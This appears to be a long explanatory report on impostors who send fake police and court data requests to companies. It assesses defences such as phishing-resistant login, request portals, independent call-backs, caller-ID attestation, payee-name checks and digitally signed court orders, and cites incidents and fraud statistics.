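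CyberOhio also advises governments to keep their old domains after moving to new ones. If a police force lets its old domain lapse, an impostor can register it and send email from addresses that companies already have on file as genuine. The messages would pass every email check, and the domain's age would not raise suspicion either.

An email from a stolen sheriff's account passes email checks because the sheriff's own server sent and signed it. Kodex reports a US case in which stalkers learned an online performer's home address after several fake emergency requests went out from one compromised police account.

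Its list of suspect police and government domains for the second quarter of 2025 suggests that impostors use different routes in different countries. All the American domains were lookalikes, while the genuine domains that hackers had got into belonged to bodies in other countries, including Italy, Thailand, Brazil and Pakistan. American police have no common way of naming their domains, so a cheap lookalike may often be enough to impersonate them. But sellers also advertise real American accounts, so the difference seen in one quarter may not last.

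### Logins that resist phishing

Matt Donahue of Kodex told Krebs on Security (2024) that criminals mostly get into police mailboxes through phishing emails and malware that steals passwords. A second login step, such as a code sent to the officer's phone, makes a stolen password much less useful. But someone fooled into typing a password on a fake page will often type the code there too, and the impostor can use it on the real site within seconds.

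With *phishing-resistant* login, the officer doesn't type anything. When the officer sets it up, a device creates a pair of keys, gives the public key to the email service and keeps the private key. At each login, the service sends a new random number, and the device signs it together with the domain the browser is connected to. On a fake page the domain is wrong, so the device does not produce a signature that the real service would accept.

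The device can be a *hardware key*, a small gadget that plugs into a computer and never releases its private key. A *passkey* works the same way but is stored on a phone or computer and often copied to the owner's other devices. Passkeys are more convenient, but their safety depends partly on how secure the account that copies them is.

This is the most promising defence against AI-written phishing because it does not rely on officers noticing anything suspicious. Even if an AI agent wrote an email that got an officer to open a fake login page, as the phishing experiments suggest it could, it might still not get into the mailbox.

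Attackers still have other ways in. Malware on an officer's computer can take over a session after the officer logs in. An impostor can phone the help desk and ask for a reset, as someone apparently did at Clorox. Hackers can also break into the mail system. In 2022 a member of the community behind fake emergency requests told Krebs on Security that hackers often got in through the agency's website and then created new email accounts. Secure logins for existing officers would not prevent that, so a force also has to keep its servers up to date.

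Only the police force can require phishing-resistant login for its mailboxes. A phone company that receives an email cannot tell whether the sender is an officer who logged in with a hardware key or a hacker who bought the password. Forces have a weak incentive to adopt this protection, because they bear the cost and inconvenience while most of the harm from a stolen account falls on strangers whose data a company releases. Donahue said that far too many forces in the United States and abroad do not require phishing-resistant login.

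CISA enforces a second login step for accounts on the .gov registrar (CISA, *The .gov Domain Helping Mitigate Election Office Cybersecurity and Impersonation Risks*, 2024). This makes it harder to steal a county's domain but does not protect the mailboxes of the officers who use that domain.

A company has some leverage because it can stop accepting requests by email and make officers log in to a website where the company, or a firm it hires, sets the rules.

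### How request portals work

Most companies have not done this. Kodex looked at about 700 companies in a directory kept by SEARCH, an American consortium for justice information, and found that about 80% accept police requests by email. Kodex sells an alternative to email, so it has an interest in this finding, but the directory is public and others can check it. The figure also counts companies rather than requests, and some of the companies that receive the most requests have their own portals. A company that accepts requests by email may still check them in other ways.

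According to Krebs on Security, Google, Microsoft and Meta each ran a portal for police in 2022, while Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile still took emergency requests by fax. Kodex now lists AT&T among its customers. Donahue said in 2024 that 60 technology companies were routing all their police requests through Kodex, and by mid-2025 Kodex claimed over 90,000 government users.

Police request portals can provide safeguards that an email address alone does not. On Kodex, an officer signs up with an agency email address but has to pass further verification before sending emergency requests. If an account without this clearance tries to send one, Kodex warns the company it was meant for. A portal can also tie an account to approved devices, so that a login from an unfamiliar computer triggers another check.

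Portals can also pool what companies know. When an officer sends a request through Kodex to Twilio, a communications company, Twilio can see whether the same officer or agency has approached other Kodex customers, which internet addresses the officer has used, and how old the email address is. It cannot see the requests that other customers, such as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, receive. An impostor who emails the same story to ten companies looks like a first-time requester to each, but a shared portal would let the companies see the pattern.

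Kodex gives each agency a reputation score, which Donahue compares to a credit rating. Officials with a long record of valid requests score higher than someone sending an emergency request for the first time. For that first emergency request, the company sees a warning that Kodex has verified the email domain but is still trying to verify the emergency.

A reputation score works best against newcomers, such as an impostor with a lookalike domain. Someone who takes over a long-standing officer's portal account inherits the officer's good score. The portal then has to detect a change in behaviour, such as a login from another country or a sudden run of requests about cryptocurrency investors. An AI agent that had read the officer's old messages could keep to the usual subjects and hours, but it would have to send few requests to stay inconspicuous and so would lose much of its advantage in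 speed.

Some of these checks have caught account takeovers. Kodex identified a compromised Rwandan police domain from suspicious details that someone entered when registering. It also blocked an attempt to register with an address from the French tax authority, whose users' passwords had leaked.

When Kodex finds that hackers have got into a police domain, it warns all its customers and suspends every account on the domain until the officers verify themselves again, according to Kodex's *Understanding the Threat of Law Enforcement Email Compromise*. This protects subscribers, but it also shuts out honest officers, perhaps during an emergency. Kodex has described a 2025 case in which it restricted accounts at the Rio de Janeiro police after malicious activity, but a commander it had already verified still got emergency data from Discord about a threat to a Lady Gaga concert. Kodex has not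 published how many genuine officers its suspensions delay.

The best figures on results come from 2024. Over twelve months, Kodex handled 1,597 emergency requests, and 485 of them, about 30%, failed a second check. It also suspended nearly 4,000 police users, 460 of them in the United States. A genuine request can fail the check if the officer goes off duty before anyone can confirm it. But even if only half the failures were fakes, about 15% of the emergency requests were fraudulent, far more than most companies seem to assume. The sample is small, about as many emergency requests as Verizon receives in eight days. It may also overstate the problem elsewhere, because impostors may target the cryptocurrency exchanges and technology firms that Kodex serves more often than other companies.

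Donahue also said in 2022 that emergencies made up less than 3% of requests through Kodex, compared with 5% to 30% elsewhere. This may be because portals discourage impostors and officers who exaggerate the urgency, or because officers in a hurry bypass them. Kodex itself says that companies with portals often still accept urgent requests by email. An impostor can use email too, so a portal gives little protection if the company still accepts emergency requests that way.

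Most of this comes from Kodex. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, is an independent supporter of portals. Android Authority quotes him as urging companies to push police towards them because they can "better detect account takeovers". But Facebook had long had a portal when its parent company, Meta, gave data to impostors in 2021, and it is unclear whether those requests came through it.

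### How impostors got into portals

In October 2023 hackers were discussing and sharing screenshots of Kodex accounts they had broken into. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants*, one account seemed to belong to a national police force, and its request screen listed Meta, LinkedIn, Snapchat, Coinbase, the investment firm Fidelity and many others. Someone with a stolen police email account can contact the same companies, but a portal lists them in one place. Slashdot's summary of the report, *Hackers Compromise Accounts of Kodex*, adds that there was no evidence that the hackers had obtained data this way.

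Sellers still advertise portal accounts. In February 2026, one asked $2,000 for a Kodex login, twice the same seller's price for a US police mailbox. Other criminals have offered government mailboxes for as little as $40, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacked Law Enforcement and Government Email Accounts Sold on Dark Web*. The higher price suggests that portal accounts are harder to get or more useful, though it may only reflect what one seller hoped to charge. Kodex says that it has already blocked some of the advertised accounts and that the sellers are cheating other criminals. Miller-Osborn (2026) takes the threat more seriously in *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access*, advising companies to confirm emergency requests by phone even when they arrive through Kodex.

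An impostor was able to register an account in Google's portal for police requests. In September 2025, a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed on Telegram to have access to the portal, called the Law Enforcement Request System, and to an FBI background check system (Paganini 2025, *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*). Google confirmed that someone had created a fraudulent account in the portal, but said it had disabled the account and that "no requests were made" with it (Abrams, *Google confirms fraudulent account created in law enforcement portal*).

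Nobody lost any data, but Google's registration process had accepted someone who was not a police officer. The group drew attention to the account by boasting about it. A stalker would have kept quiet and sent a request, and it is unclear whether Google would have discovered the account first. A reviewer would still have had to approve the request, but might have been less suspicious than usual because it came from a registered user.

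### Which routes each measure closes

The table compares the measures against the four routes that impostors have used or tried.

| Measure | Unofficial address | Lookalike domain | Account takeover | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | No | No | No | No |
| Accepting only .gov addresses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Phishing-resistant login at the police force | No | No | Largely | No |
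| Request portal, with the email route closed | Yes | Largely, if it verifies new officers well | Partly | Rarely |

The email checks don't block any of the four routes, but other measures depend on them. For example, a rule that accepts only .gov addresses is worthless if anyone can forge one. Few companies could adopt that rule, though, because it would turn away every foreign force and, for now, most local police.

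A portal and phishing-resistant login work well together because the portal keeps out strangers and the login makes it harder to steal an officer's identity and use it on the portal. But the portal itself also needs a secure login. If it lets officers reset their passwords by email, anyone who controls an officer's mailbox can get in. Neither measure stops an officer who abuses a genuine account.

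### One portal for many companies

On 1 October 2025 Kodex's website, its portal and some of its email went offline for almost four hours. Kodex's *Update of Outage On October 1, 2025* (2025) explains that the company's domain registrar froze the domain after receiving a fake legal order to seize it. Hackers claimed responsibility. Kodex did not name the registrar, and said that the domain never changed hands and that nobody got into its systems or saw customer data.

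So a forged legal request took down the service of a company that screens such requests, because the company's registrar had weaker checks than the company did. A transfer of the domain would have been much worse than a freeze, because the new owner could have put a copy of Kodex's login page at the genuine address and received email meant for Kodex's staff.

The outage probably delayed few emergencies. At the rate Kodex reported in 2024, it would receive less than one emergency request in four hours. A carrier the size of Verizon would receive more than 30 in that time, so an outage would do much more harm if large carriers came to depend on one portal.

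A central portal is also an attractive target for spies, because its records show whom the police are investigating. Donahue told Krebs on Security in 2022 that Kodex knew about the danger and kept each customer's data separate. That should limit what an intruder can take through one customer's account, but it doesn't stop an impostor with a police account from sending requests to many companies.

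If each company ran its own portal, one outage would not affect them all, but officers would have to register many times, and a company could not see that an impostor had just tried the same story elsewhere. The shared portal is probably still better for smaller companies, which have no staff to vet police forces around the world, but they need a fallback for emergencies during an outage. If that fallback is an ordinary mailbox, an attacker who can take the portal offline, even briefly, can make those companies go back to trusting email at a time the attacker chooses.

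## Does calling back on a second channel work?

The group that deceived Charter in 2025 also emailed a fake subpoena to Amazon and recorded the call when a reviewer there tried to verify it. The reviewer had called the number given in the email and reached the impostor who sent it. Switching from email to phone did not provide out-of-band confirmation, which requires a channel the sender does not control.

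A call-back is useful if the recipient starts the contact and uses contact details from a source the sender could not influence. Miller-Osborn advises companies to call the police department's official, publicly listed number before they answer an emergency request. Public listings still need some care, because criminals put up fake government websites and an AI agent could quickly build one with its own phone number. It is safer to use a number the company recorded months earlier, or one from a directory that outsiders can't edit.

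For an ordinary subpoena, a sound call-back could go like this:

1. The reviewer ignores every phone number, link and address in the message and its attachments.
2. The reviewer finds the agency's main number in the company's own records or an official directory.
3. The reviewer calls and asks for the records desk, which keeps the case files, rather than for the officer who signed.
4. The reviewer gives the case number and asks which officer has the case and what the agency has requested. The desk should supply these details itself, because a busy clerk may say yes to anything a caller reads out.
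5. The company sends the data only to an address it already had on file or that the desk has confirmed, and notes who confirmed the request.

Calling back takes time, but large companies could staff it. If each call took ten minutes, confirming all 93,805 subpoenas that Verizon received in the first half of 2026 would have taken about 86 hours of work a day, or roughly eleven people on eight-hour shifts. Verizon could reduce that by calling only when a request came from a new address or asked for something unusual.

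### How much a second check adds

Suppose a company's email check misses 10% of fake requests, and its call-back also misses 10%. If an impostor who gets past the email check is no more likely than any other to get past the call, the checks are independent and together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if whoever controls the email also answers the phone, the call catches nobody and the company still misses 10%.

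Most cases fall somewhere in between, because only some impostors control both channels:

share of fakes accepted = a × (c + (1 − c) × b)

Here *a* is the share of fakes that pass the email check, *c* is the share of those impostors who also control the second channel, and *b* is the share of the rest that the call-back misses. The table sets *a* and *b* at 10%.

| Impostors who also control the second channel | Share of fakes accepted | Accepted out of 500 fakes |
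|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 50% | 5.5% | about 28 |
| All | 10.0% | 50 |

If a fifth of the impostors control both channels, almost three times as many fakes get through as when the channels are truly separate. Training reviewers to ask better questions can't make up for this. Even if the call caught every impostor who didn't control the phone, 10 of the 500 fakes would still succeed, twice as many as with an imperfect call on a truly separate channel.

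Skipping the call has the same effect as letting the impostor answer it. If reviewers skip one call in five, 14 fakes get through even when no impostor controls the phone.

### How one impostor can control both channels

The simplest way is to supply the contact details, as the impostor did with Amazon and as Apple's emergency form also allows.

An impostor can also call first and fake the number that appears on the reviewer's screen. The group that deceived Charter did this with the numbers of police and sheriff's offices, according to AppleInsider's *Hackers posed as law enforcement to gain private Apple account data*. Faking a number doesn't redirect calls made to it, so a reviewer who hangs up and dials the sheriff's office will reach the real office.

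Calling back is not safe if the impostor has hijacked the line. A criminal who persuades a phone company to move an officer's number to a new SIM card, or who switches on call forwarding, will receive the reviewer's call. None of the known fake police requests clearly involved a hijacked line. An officer's mobile is probably easier to hijack than an agency's main line, which is another reason to call the main line.

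Two channels may also depend on one account. The seller Miller-Osborn found offered both US police mailboxes and access to the Kodex portal. Someone who bought both could send a request through the portal and then confirm it from the officer's real email address, which would look to the reviewer like two separate confirmations. Some offices also run their phones on the same computer network as their email, so a hacker with deep access to an agency's network might be able to intercept calls too. The New York Fed had this problem in 2016, when it sent questions to Bangladesh Bank over the same SWIFT connection that the hackers were using.

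An honest person at the agency can also give false reassurance. The impostors who wrote to Charter used the name of a real officer, so a switchboard operator could truthfully have said that he worked there, but that would not have shown that he sent the request. The reviewer has to ask someone with access to the case file. An ordinary subpoena can wait until the records desk opens, though some emergencies leave no time for a call.

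### What caller ID can prove

Phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to detect faked numbers, described in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator. The phone company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed record with the calling number, the company's name and a grade. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a public key and can use the result to decide whether to block or label the call.

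| Grade | What the signing phone company asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It can identify its customer and has verified that the customer may use this number |
| B | It can identify its customer but has not verified the right to use this number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for A or B |

An A attestation covers only the number, not who is speaking or whether there is a real case. An impostor calling from a phone registered in his own name can correctly receive an A, just as a lookalike domain can pass every email check.

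Many calls also arrive unsigned. TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found signatures on 54.8% of calls reaching its customers, and an A on 33.8%. In February 44.5% were signed, which TransNexus attributed to older parts of the phone network that can't carry the signature. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) found that 85% of calls between the largest US carriers were signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of calls between smaller ones. A genuine call from a rural sheriff's office could therefore easily arrive unsigned, so reviewers can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

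Some phone companies give an A rating to calls that don't deserve one. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that used a faked number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, after taking a customer's word that the customer had the right to the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half carried an A or a B. In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to block unauthenticated calls and banning them from routing calls in ways that remove the signature.

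These changes would make incoming calls more trustworthy, but a reviewer who hangs up and dials a known number doesn't need them. *BVI* (2026), a proposal for verifying callers' identity claims, argues that services that show a company's name when it calls aren't enough, because the screen is what an attacker can control most easily.

### What can replace a familiar voice?

Recognising someone used to be a reasonable check, and the New York Fed relied on it after the Bangladesh theft. But voice clones have often deceived listeners in experiments, and fake faces deceived the employee at Arup. A person's recognition of a voice or face should therefore no longer count as confirmation.

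Software may still do better. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the trade body for British banks, calls voice-recognition software an effective tool in telephone banking, where fraud losses fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million. But it also attributes the decline partly to fewer people using telephone banking, and it gives no figures on how well the software detects cloned voices.

Institutions that deal with each other regularly can agree on *code words*. A company and its bank could choose them in person, so that an attacker can't find them in a mailbox or a public video. The person checking the request should ask for the word and never offer it. Anyone who hears a code word can reuse it, so a list of single-use words is safer than one permanent password. Code words would not work between a phone company and thousands of police agencies, most of which it rarely hears from.

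A *one-time code* works between institutions that have registered with each other. The institution that receives a request sends a random number to a phone or app it already has on file, and the requester reads it back. A correct code shows that the requester either has access to the registered device or has persuaded someone else to reveal the code. UK Finance reports that British criminals often trick cardholders into revealing the codes their banks send, then use them to buy goods or add the card to a digital wallet. Fraud with stolen card details rose from 1.4 million cases in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits codes and similar checks with reducing the loss per case, though they don't seem to have stopped the attempts.

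If the message read "this code releases a customer's phone records" instead of giving only a number, an officer who received it unexpectedly would be more likely to notice the fraud.

Requiring a *second named approver* means an impostor has to deceive two people. Companies often require two signatures for large payments, but the second adds little unless that approver makes a separate call to an independently found number instead of relying on what the first person heard. The private bank that fell for a law firm partner's cloned voice might have stopped the payment by calling another partner, though it is unclear what checks it made.

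For police requests, the agency's records desk is usually the best source of confirmation. The recipient should ask the desk whether the agency sent this particular demand, because someone reading a stolen mailbox can copy a real case number. This check also makes fraud harder for a corrupt officer, who would have to put a false entry in the case file as well as send the request.

### Checking the payee's name

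The best evidence on large-scale confirmation comes from bank transfers. In the UK, *Confirmation of Payee* compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account before the money leaves. The EU has had a similar service, *Verification of Payee*, since 9 October 2025. In both services, the payer's bank contacts the payee's bank. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists the four possible answers in the EU: match, close match (the payer then sees the real name), no match, and verification not possible. The payer decides whether to go ahead.

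This check meets both conditions for a good call-back. The payer's bank starts the contact, and a criminal who sends a false invoice does not control the receiving bank's records. The check also runs automatically, so nobody can forget to do it.

The UK's six largest banking groups, which handled about 90% of bank transfers, had the service running by 30 June 2020, according to the trade publication Electronic Payments International. It has since spread to more than 300 firms and covers over 99% of transactions on the two main systems for same-day transfers, according to *Thought piece from Kate Fitzgerald*, written for the Payment Systems Regulator, which required the expansion.

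In its loss figures, UK Finance separates frauds that divert a payment, which a name check might catch, from frauds in which the victim pays the intended person, but that person is a fraudster.

| Type of fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False invoices and changed bank details | £68.8m | £56.7m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| All frauds that divert a payment, including false invoices | £220.3m | £284.2m | £160.1m | £139.3m |
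| Frauds by the intended payee | £200.5m | £298.8m | £323.9m | £437.2m |

Between 2020 and 2025, cases of invoice fraud fell by 51%, from 4,721 to 2,305, and losses fell by 40%. Over the same period, losses to fraudulent sellers, investment schemes and romance scams more than doubled. A useful name check would produce this pattern, because it makes diverting payments harder but gives no warning when the name is correct. The growth of the other frauds suggests that some criminals changed their methods.

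Other explanations are hard to rule out. Comparable figures begin in 2020, the year the service started, so there is no earlier baseline. Losses from diverted payments rose in 2021, when most transfers already had the check. British banks had also been running public campaigns and, from 2019, many followed a voluntary code on refunding victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the regulator, reports that in October 2024 banks gained more time to hold suspicious payments. That evaluation did not cover the name check.

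The main rival explanation for the fall in invoice fraud losses is a rule that has required banks to refund most victims since October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that the rule cut losses on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, by about 21%. But the rule can't explain most of the decline, because annual losses from invoice fraud fell by 37% between 2020 and 2024, and the rule applied for less than three months of that time.

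According to Vixio, a regulatory news service, the regulator concluded in 2021 that the name check had reduced misdirected payments and prevented an even larger rise in fraud, but would not be enough alone. That still seems fair. The name check probably helped to reduce invoice fraud, but how much is unknown.

The EU has no useful figures yet on fraud since the new check began. Irish payment fraud rose by 27% to €179 million in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), but the check ran for only the last twelve weeks of that year. Tietoevry Banking, a financial technology firm, claims that the Dutch name check cut fraud by 81%. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* repeats this figure without explaining how it was measured, so the figure deserves little weight.

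Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026) reports 57.4 million checks in under five months on the system run by Latvia's central bank. In a survey, 68% of Latvians had noticed such checks, and half of those said the checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers, which include mistyped account numbers as well as fraud.

### Too many warnings

Payee warnings are only useful if people take them seriously, and most are probably false alarms. In Luxembourg, 14% of checks returned "no match" and another 7% could not be completed, according to *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, from the country's banking association, ABBL. The Irish central bank estimates that fraud affects about one payment in 10,000. If both rates applied to the same 10,000 transfers, about 1,400 would trigger a "no match" and only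 one would be fraudulent. The comparison is rough because the Irish rate covers many kinds of payment, but a payer who sees a mismatch has good reason to suspect that a nickname or a company's trading name caused it.

French banks had worried that the warnings would discourage transfers. *Verification of Payee*, from the French bank Natixis, reports that 80% of 180 million checks in the first month gave a full or partial match, and that there was little effect on the volume of payments. This suggests that most people who saw a warning corrected the name or paid anyway.

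A police records desk would face the same problem if it often failed to find genuine requests. Reviewers would learn that "we have no record of that" usually meant the request hadn't been filed yet, and would start to release data anyway. An agency that wants companies to call back therefore has to log its requests before it sends them.

### How often do staff skip the call?

No phone company appears to publish how often its reviewers call an agency back, or how often they skip a callback their own rules require. The failures at Discord and Revolut, and the one Clorox alleges at its help desk, suggest that skipping is common. But we can't estimate a rate from these cases, because fake requests caught by a callback rarely make the news.

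The closest experimental evidence is the role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues, in which a third of participants gave an AI caller confidential information even after a clear warning about fraud.

An impostor can make a reviewer more tempted to skip the callback by inventing urgency, as Glauner did with Verizon. An AI agent could instead answer every follow-up email promptly and in detail, until the reviewer felt a call would be a waste of time.

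Companies could require reviewers to call back by using software that blocks the release of records until the reviewer enters the number dialled, where they found it and who answered. A reviewer could still invent these details, but a supervisor could check them against the phone log. Companies could also send their own reviewers fake requests to measure how often they call back, a rate that is missing from the public record.

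Companies have more reason to do this when they pay for their mistakes. After British banks had to refund victims, the firms with the most fraud improved the most, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Australia is taking a similar approach, with penalties of up to A$50 million for banks, phone companies and online platforms that fail to meet their duties to prevent scams. Most of those duties take effect after March 2027. US phone companies have no comparable duty to compensate a subscriber whose address they give to an impostor.

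## Can digital signatures prove that an order is real?

A call-back takes several minutes because someone at the agency has to answer the phone and find the case. Software can check a digital signature in under a second, at any hour, without help from anyone at the agency. The check shows whether the document was signed with a court's private key and whether anyone has changed it since. It doesn't show whether an unauthorized person has the key or whether the facts behind the order are true.

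### One order, step by step

Suppose a county judge approves a search warrant for the location history of one phone number, and the clerk has to send the warrant to a phone company.

1. The clerk's system computes a *hash* of the finished file, a string of fixed length that a formula produces from the file's contents. Changing one digit of the phone number would produce a completely different hash.
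2. The system signs the hash with the court's private key and attaches the result to the file.
3. It also attaches a *certificate*, which ties the court's public key to the court's name. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that checks identities, has signed the certificate with its own key.
4. The phone company's software computes the hash of the file it received and uses the court's public key to compare it with the signature.
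5. The software follows the *certificate chain*. It checks the authority's signature on the court's certificate, then the signature of whoever vouches for that authority, until it reaches a body that the phone company already trusts to vouch for courts.
6. It checks whether the authority has revoked the certificate, as it should if someone loses or steals the key.
7. It checks that the certificate was valid when the court signed and that the warrant has not expired. A time stamp from an outside service is better evidence than the date on the document, because a thief with the key could backdate an order.
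8. A reviewer checks that this court has the power to issue this kind of order.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, shows why only the holder of the private key can sign. The court publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Suppose the warrant's hash is 4. The court raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The phone company raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the warrant so that its hash is 5, the numbers no longer match, and they can't calculate a new signature without the 7. Anyone could work out the 7 here, because it is easy to see that 33 is 3 times 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and the scheme is safe only as long as nobody can find their factors.

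Checking that the court has the power to make the order is the hardest step to automate. A certificate normally identifies the court but doesn't list which orders it may make, so the company needs a lawyer or its own table of the orders each court may make.

### Four frauds

| Fraud | Does the signature match the file? | Does the chain reach a trusted body? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered order | No | Yes | Fails |
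| Invented court | Yes | No | Fails |
| Stolen key | Yes | Yes | Passes until the authority revokes the certificate |
| Lying official | Yes | Yes | Passes throughout |

In the first fraud, someone takes a genuine signed warrant and replaces the phone number with another person's. This changes the hash, so the software rejects the file.

An impostor who invents a court can create a pair of keys and produce a mathematically valid signature. The signature fails only because nobody the company trusts has certified the key as a court's, so the company has to choose carefully whom it trusts. Commercial authorities certify many kinds of customer, so a reviewer who accepts any signature that a PDF reader marks as valid could accept one from a shell company with an official-sounding name.

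An order signed with a stolen key passes every check until the court notices the theft. An impostor who sends 20 orders a day could send 200 convincing ones if the court takes ten days to notice, but only 20 if it notices the next morning. An AI agent could send far more in either period. Courts can discover a theft sooner by comparing the log of everything their key has signed with the orders their judges made.

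Lying officials are harder to guard against. A clerk who signs an order that no judge approved leaves an entry in the log, so the same comparison might expose the fraud afterwards. But if a detective misleads an honest judge, the resulting order is real, and the company cannot detect the lie from the document.

Digital signatures from courts make some insider frauds harder. CyberScoop's *Wyden bill would require digital signatures for sensitive court orders* cites a New York prosecutor guilty of illegal wiretapping who had forged judges' signatures. Her forgeries would not have worked on a phone company that checked for a signature made with the court's key.

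An impostor could also leave a genuine order untouched and redirect the records it requests. Someone with access to a detective's mailbox could forward a signed warrant to the phone company and ask it to send the records to a new address. The signature would still be valid because it covers only the warrant, not the email around it. To prevent this, the court can put the return address in the signed text, and the company can refuse to send records anywhere else.

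### The American bill

In July 2021, Senators Ron Wyden, Thom Tillis and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021*, which would have required U.S. courts to sign their orders digitally. Forgers had been copying judges' signatures from scans of real orders and pasting them into fake ones, according to *The Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act* (2021), from Wyden's office. They used the fakes to get phone companies to carry out illegal wiretaps and websites to remove unflattering reviews. The review site Yelp and Free Law Project, which publishes court records, endorsed the bill, according to the office's *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (2021).

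The bill covered wiretap orders, search warrants, and orders to disclose stored data, remove online content or seize domain names, among others. Its coverage of domain seizures would have been relevant to the fake seizure order that took Kodex offline in 2025.

The bill set a slow timetable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have had two years to propose technical standards, which the administrative office of the federal courts would then have issued. Within two years of their release, at least one district court in each federal circuit would have had to sign its orders, and within four years every federal court would have. Six years after the release, federal courts could no longer have issued unsigned orders of these kinds, and state courts' unsigned orders would have lost much of their force. The federal judiciary could have extended the six years to eight. Even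 if the bill had passed the day it was introduced and every deadline had been met without an extension, unsigned orders could have stayed valid until 2029.

The bill's most useful provision would have reversed much of the legal pressure on carriers to accept any order that looks valid. Once the rules took full effect, courts could not have held anyone in contempt for ignoring an unsigned order, and a company that obeyed one would have lost the legal protection it normally has when it hands over data.

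It also provided for a free signing service run by a federal agency, so that a small court would not have to guard its own long-term keys. Anyone who received an order could check it for free on a public website. Each federal court would need a written plan for lost or stolen keys, and a state court would have to certify that it had one.

If a court's signing system failed, the Attorney General could confirm an order and have it delivered in person, with a certificate of authenticity. The Justice Department would publish a list of courts with broken systems, and the company would have to check it, so an impostor could not simply claim that the court's system was down and attach an unsigned warrant.

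The bill's signature requirement would not have covered emergency data requests, although Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* presents the bill as a response to them. It would not have covered subpoenas either, although Wyden said he had written legislation "to stamp out forged warrants and subpoenas". Of the 160,060 subpoenas, warrants and emergency requests that Verizon received in the first half of 2026, only the warrants, about a fifth, would have needed a signature. The requirement would have stopped Robert Glauner's fake warrants but not the emergency request that deceived Discord.

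ProPublica's *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

Wyden has since sponsored a related bill that covers many of the same orders, the *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Senators reintroduced it on 25 February 2026 (Dreid, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Make Gov't Admit It Perused Your Emails*). The bill is mainly about telling people that the government has spied on them, and the new chapter of law it proposes contains no signature requirement. It would still make forgery harder, because courts would have to give each surveillance target a unique case number and publish a record of the case even while the order itself was sealed.

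A phone company could then look up the number on a warrant. If the court's website had no such case, the reviewer would have a good reason to call. But a forger could copy a real number from the site. The public caption would describe the target only in general terms, so the reviewer could not tell whether the number came from a warrant for this subscriber. This bill will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

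### Which courts sign their orders?

There seems to be no public list of American courts that digitally sign their orders. The 2021 bill found that federal, state and tribal courts had "not kept pace" with other branches of government. Some judges digitally sign their PDFs, but no national rule requires it, so a company can't reject a warrant just because it lacks a digital signature.

Other parts of the US government have gone further. CISA must digitally sign its subpoenas, and by law a recipient should treat an unsigned one as invalid. The Government Publishing Office signs every bill on Congress's website. CISA's rule is a good model for other agencies, but it covers one agency that issues few subpoenas, and a phone company deals with thousands of issuers.

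The law already requires some European courts to sign electronic documents. Germany's code of criminal procedure, for example, requires judges to put a high-grade electronic signature on any electronic document they would otherwise sign by hand. A provider in another country still needs to know which signatures to expect from which courts, and the European Union has tried to solve that problem with a common channel.

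### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543 has let an authority in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over or preserve data without first going through the provider's own government. The providers covered include phone and messaging services, cloud storage and domain registrars.

The provider receives each order as a standard form, either a European Production Order Certificate or, if it only has to keep the data, a European Preservation Order Certificate. A police force can issue an order, but a judicial authority normally has to validate it first. The text adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union sets different rules for different types of data.

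| Order | Who must issue or validate it | Can police act first in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Produce subscriber details, or IP addresses needed only to identify a user | A judge, court, investigating judge or public prosecutor | Yes, if they could do so in a domestic case |
| Produce other traffic data, such as locations and records of contacts, or the contents of messages | A judge, court or investigating judge | No |
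| Preserve any data | A judge, court, investigating judge or public prosecutor | Yes, if they could do so in a domestic case |

Police who issue an order before it is validated must seek validation within 48 hours. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, police must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. In the United States, a provider may disclose even the contents of messages if it believes an officer's account of an emergency. The European rule limits what someone can obtain through this channel by faking an emergency, though an address alone is enough to put a person in danger.

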